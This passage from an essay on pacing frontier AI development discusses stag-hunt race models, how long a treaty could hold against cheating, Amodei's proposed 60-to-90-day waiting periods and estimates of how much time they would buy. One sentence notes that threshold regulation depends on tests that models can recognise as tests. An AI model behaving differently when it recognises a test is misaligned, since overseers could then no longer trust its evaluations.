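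They and Carlsmith reject this picture because a country that wins the race may still be destroyed by what it has built. In Carlsmith's example, humanity has a 50 per cent chance of extinction if our country rushes to superintelligence alone, 60 per cent if a rival gets there first, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If neither rushes, the world that follows is about halfway between one led by our country and one led by the rival.

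He doesn't say how bad a world led by the rival would be, but we can add a number for it. Let a world led by our country be worth 1, extinction 0, and a world led by the rival *v*. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 to us on average. Holding back too is worth

0.9 × (1 + *v*) ÷ 2,

which is higher as long as *v* is above 0.11. If the rival rushes, we should rush as well, because getting there first is worth 0.5 and coming second at most 0.4. So there are two stable outcomes, and each country should do whatever it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. A government that announces that its rival is bound to cheat can bring about the race it fears.

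Cooperation also depends on safety progress. If going slowly lowered the risk to 30 per cent instead of 10, *v* would have to be above 0.43. If it left the risk at 50 per cent, our country would always prefer to rush. So if Barnett is right that a delay would achieve little, governments have less reason to agree to one.

The decision to race also depends on beliefs about what winning would bring. An American official who thinks a Chinese-led world would be almost as bad as extinction has a *v* near zero and will want to race even if China stops. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the winner might not be able to dominate everyone else, and that a country which expects its rival to gain such power has a reason to attack first. Still, they accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race.

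The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes another model, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. It includes the case where the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. In this model, the country behind stops sprinting if it takes the danger of catastrophe more seriously, but having fewer chips doesn't stop it. The article argues that this counts against Amodei's first essay on pacing, which has three paragraphs on keeping chips from China and one sentence on sharing information about AI incidents with Beijing.

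### How long could a treaty hold?

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. An AI treaty would have the same problem, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity far more easily than they can find out what a few dozen researchers have discovered.

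Carlsmith thinks this is one of the biggest weaknesses of an international pause. He uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues from 2024 that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every eight months. If the leading country stops while a cheat with a fraction *s* of its computing power carries on, the cheat catches up after

8 × log₂(1 ÷ *s*) months.

With a tenth of the computing power this takes a little over two years, and with a hundredth about four and a half. But the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. At those extremes, a cheat with a hundredth of the computing power would need less than three years or almost eight.

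A pause would also slow the search for better methods, because researchers need many chips for their experiments, though AI that does research could speed it up again. Carlsmith guesses that a large group of countries could be reasonably confident of stopping anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, but might not be able to keep this up for decades. A few years would be enough if Bostrom is right that most of the safety gains come in the first year or so after general AI arrives, but not if alignment needs several decades, as some people think.

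Restarting development after a pause is also difficult. Within one country, companies can show their secrets to a regulator without showing them to each other, as drug makers do. But an international body that decided whether an American model was safe might have Chinese staff, or staff who secretly worked for China, so the United States would assume that its methods would leak. Any leak would also help secret projects, which would shorten the time the pause could hold. Countries could avoid this problem by agreeing never to approve any model, which would make the pause a permanent ban.

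Bostrom suggests a more modest deal. If American and Chinese projects were level when dangerous systems were about to appear, both governments could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period. They could let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle, which would not require anyone to reveal how a model works.

### A treaty with China or a speed limit at home

The AI Futures Project wants a larger deal, "Plan A", in which the United States and China would jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years while they prepare to develop AI safely. Semafor reports that the plan would still allow enough AI to produce unprecedented growth, but Semafor's columnist thinks it reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Lifland also mentions "Plan S", a treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. It would simply halt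 further progress, and it assumes that both countries want this.

Amodei's essay of 30 November relies much more on what one country can do. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and rejects the idea that building it is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice". He wants American law to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve future models' abilities. Anthropic will try a 14-day version now.

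Lifland answered the next day. He agrees with the waiting periods, but not with what he takes to be Amodei's view that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. If making AI safe takes many years, he argues, the American lead over China is far too short. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China was determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

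Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe good management and moderate caution will be enough, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier. That is a reason to examine the belief carefully, but it doesn't show that it is false.

AI Futures has estimated how much time Amodei's measures would gain.

- A wait of 60 to 90 days after every improvement would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five.
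- A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks.
- Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

These are middle values from a very uncertain model, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. Häggström was nearly speechless at the 14 days. He supposed that there might be six more generations of Anthropic's models between the start of runaway self-improvement and the most dangerous abilities, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

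Even a short delay can still be worthwhile. If the risk is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, two weeks of research lower it by about 0.2 percentage points. That saves some 16 million lives in expectation, while about 2.4 million people die in the same two weeks. So even a doomer who counts only people alive today should welcome Amodei's offer and ask for a longer delay.

How much these limits matter also depends on how much AI is speeding up its own development. METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that about 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI, but also describes critics who expect each further improvement to require more money and computing power. If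 the critics are right, there will be more time for safety work even without a law. If they are wrong, a few weeks' wait could soon be the only time people have to examine one model before it starts work on the next.

The two sides also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would block models that pass ability thresholds unless safety has improved to match, while AI Futures would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Thresholds allow harmless progress to continue, but regulators would have to trust tests that models can recognise as tests. A cap is easier to check, but better methods would let companies do more with the same computing power, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap.

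### An accelerationist reason to slow down

Someone can want advanced AI as soon as possible and still support pacing. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) is subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapted from a saying popular with soldiers. People who rush make mistakes, and fixing a bad enough mistake can take more time than rushing saved.

Racing to build advanced AI could cause an accident that turned the public against the technology, as Three Mile Island helped to do for nuclear power. Suppose that racing has a 20 per cent chance of causing an accident after which governments ban advanced AI for 20 years. Racing would then delay AI by an average of 4 years. If slowing down by one year halved the chance of the accident, the average delay would be 1 year plus 10 per cent of 20 years, or 3 years. An accelerationist who accepted these invented numbers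 should support the slowdown even if he thought that AI could never kill everyone. He should still oppose a five-year pause, because even if it removed every chance of a ban, it would delay AI by one year more than racing would on average.
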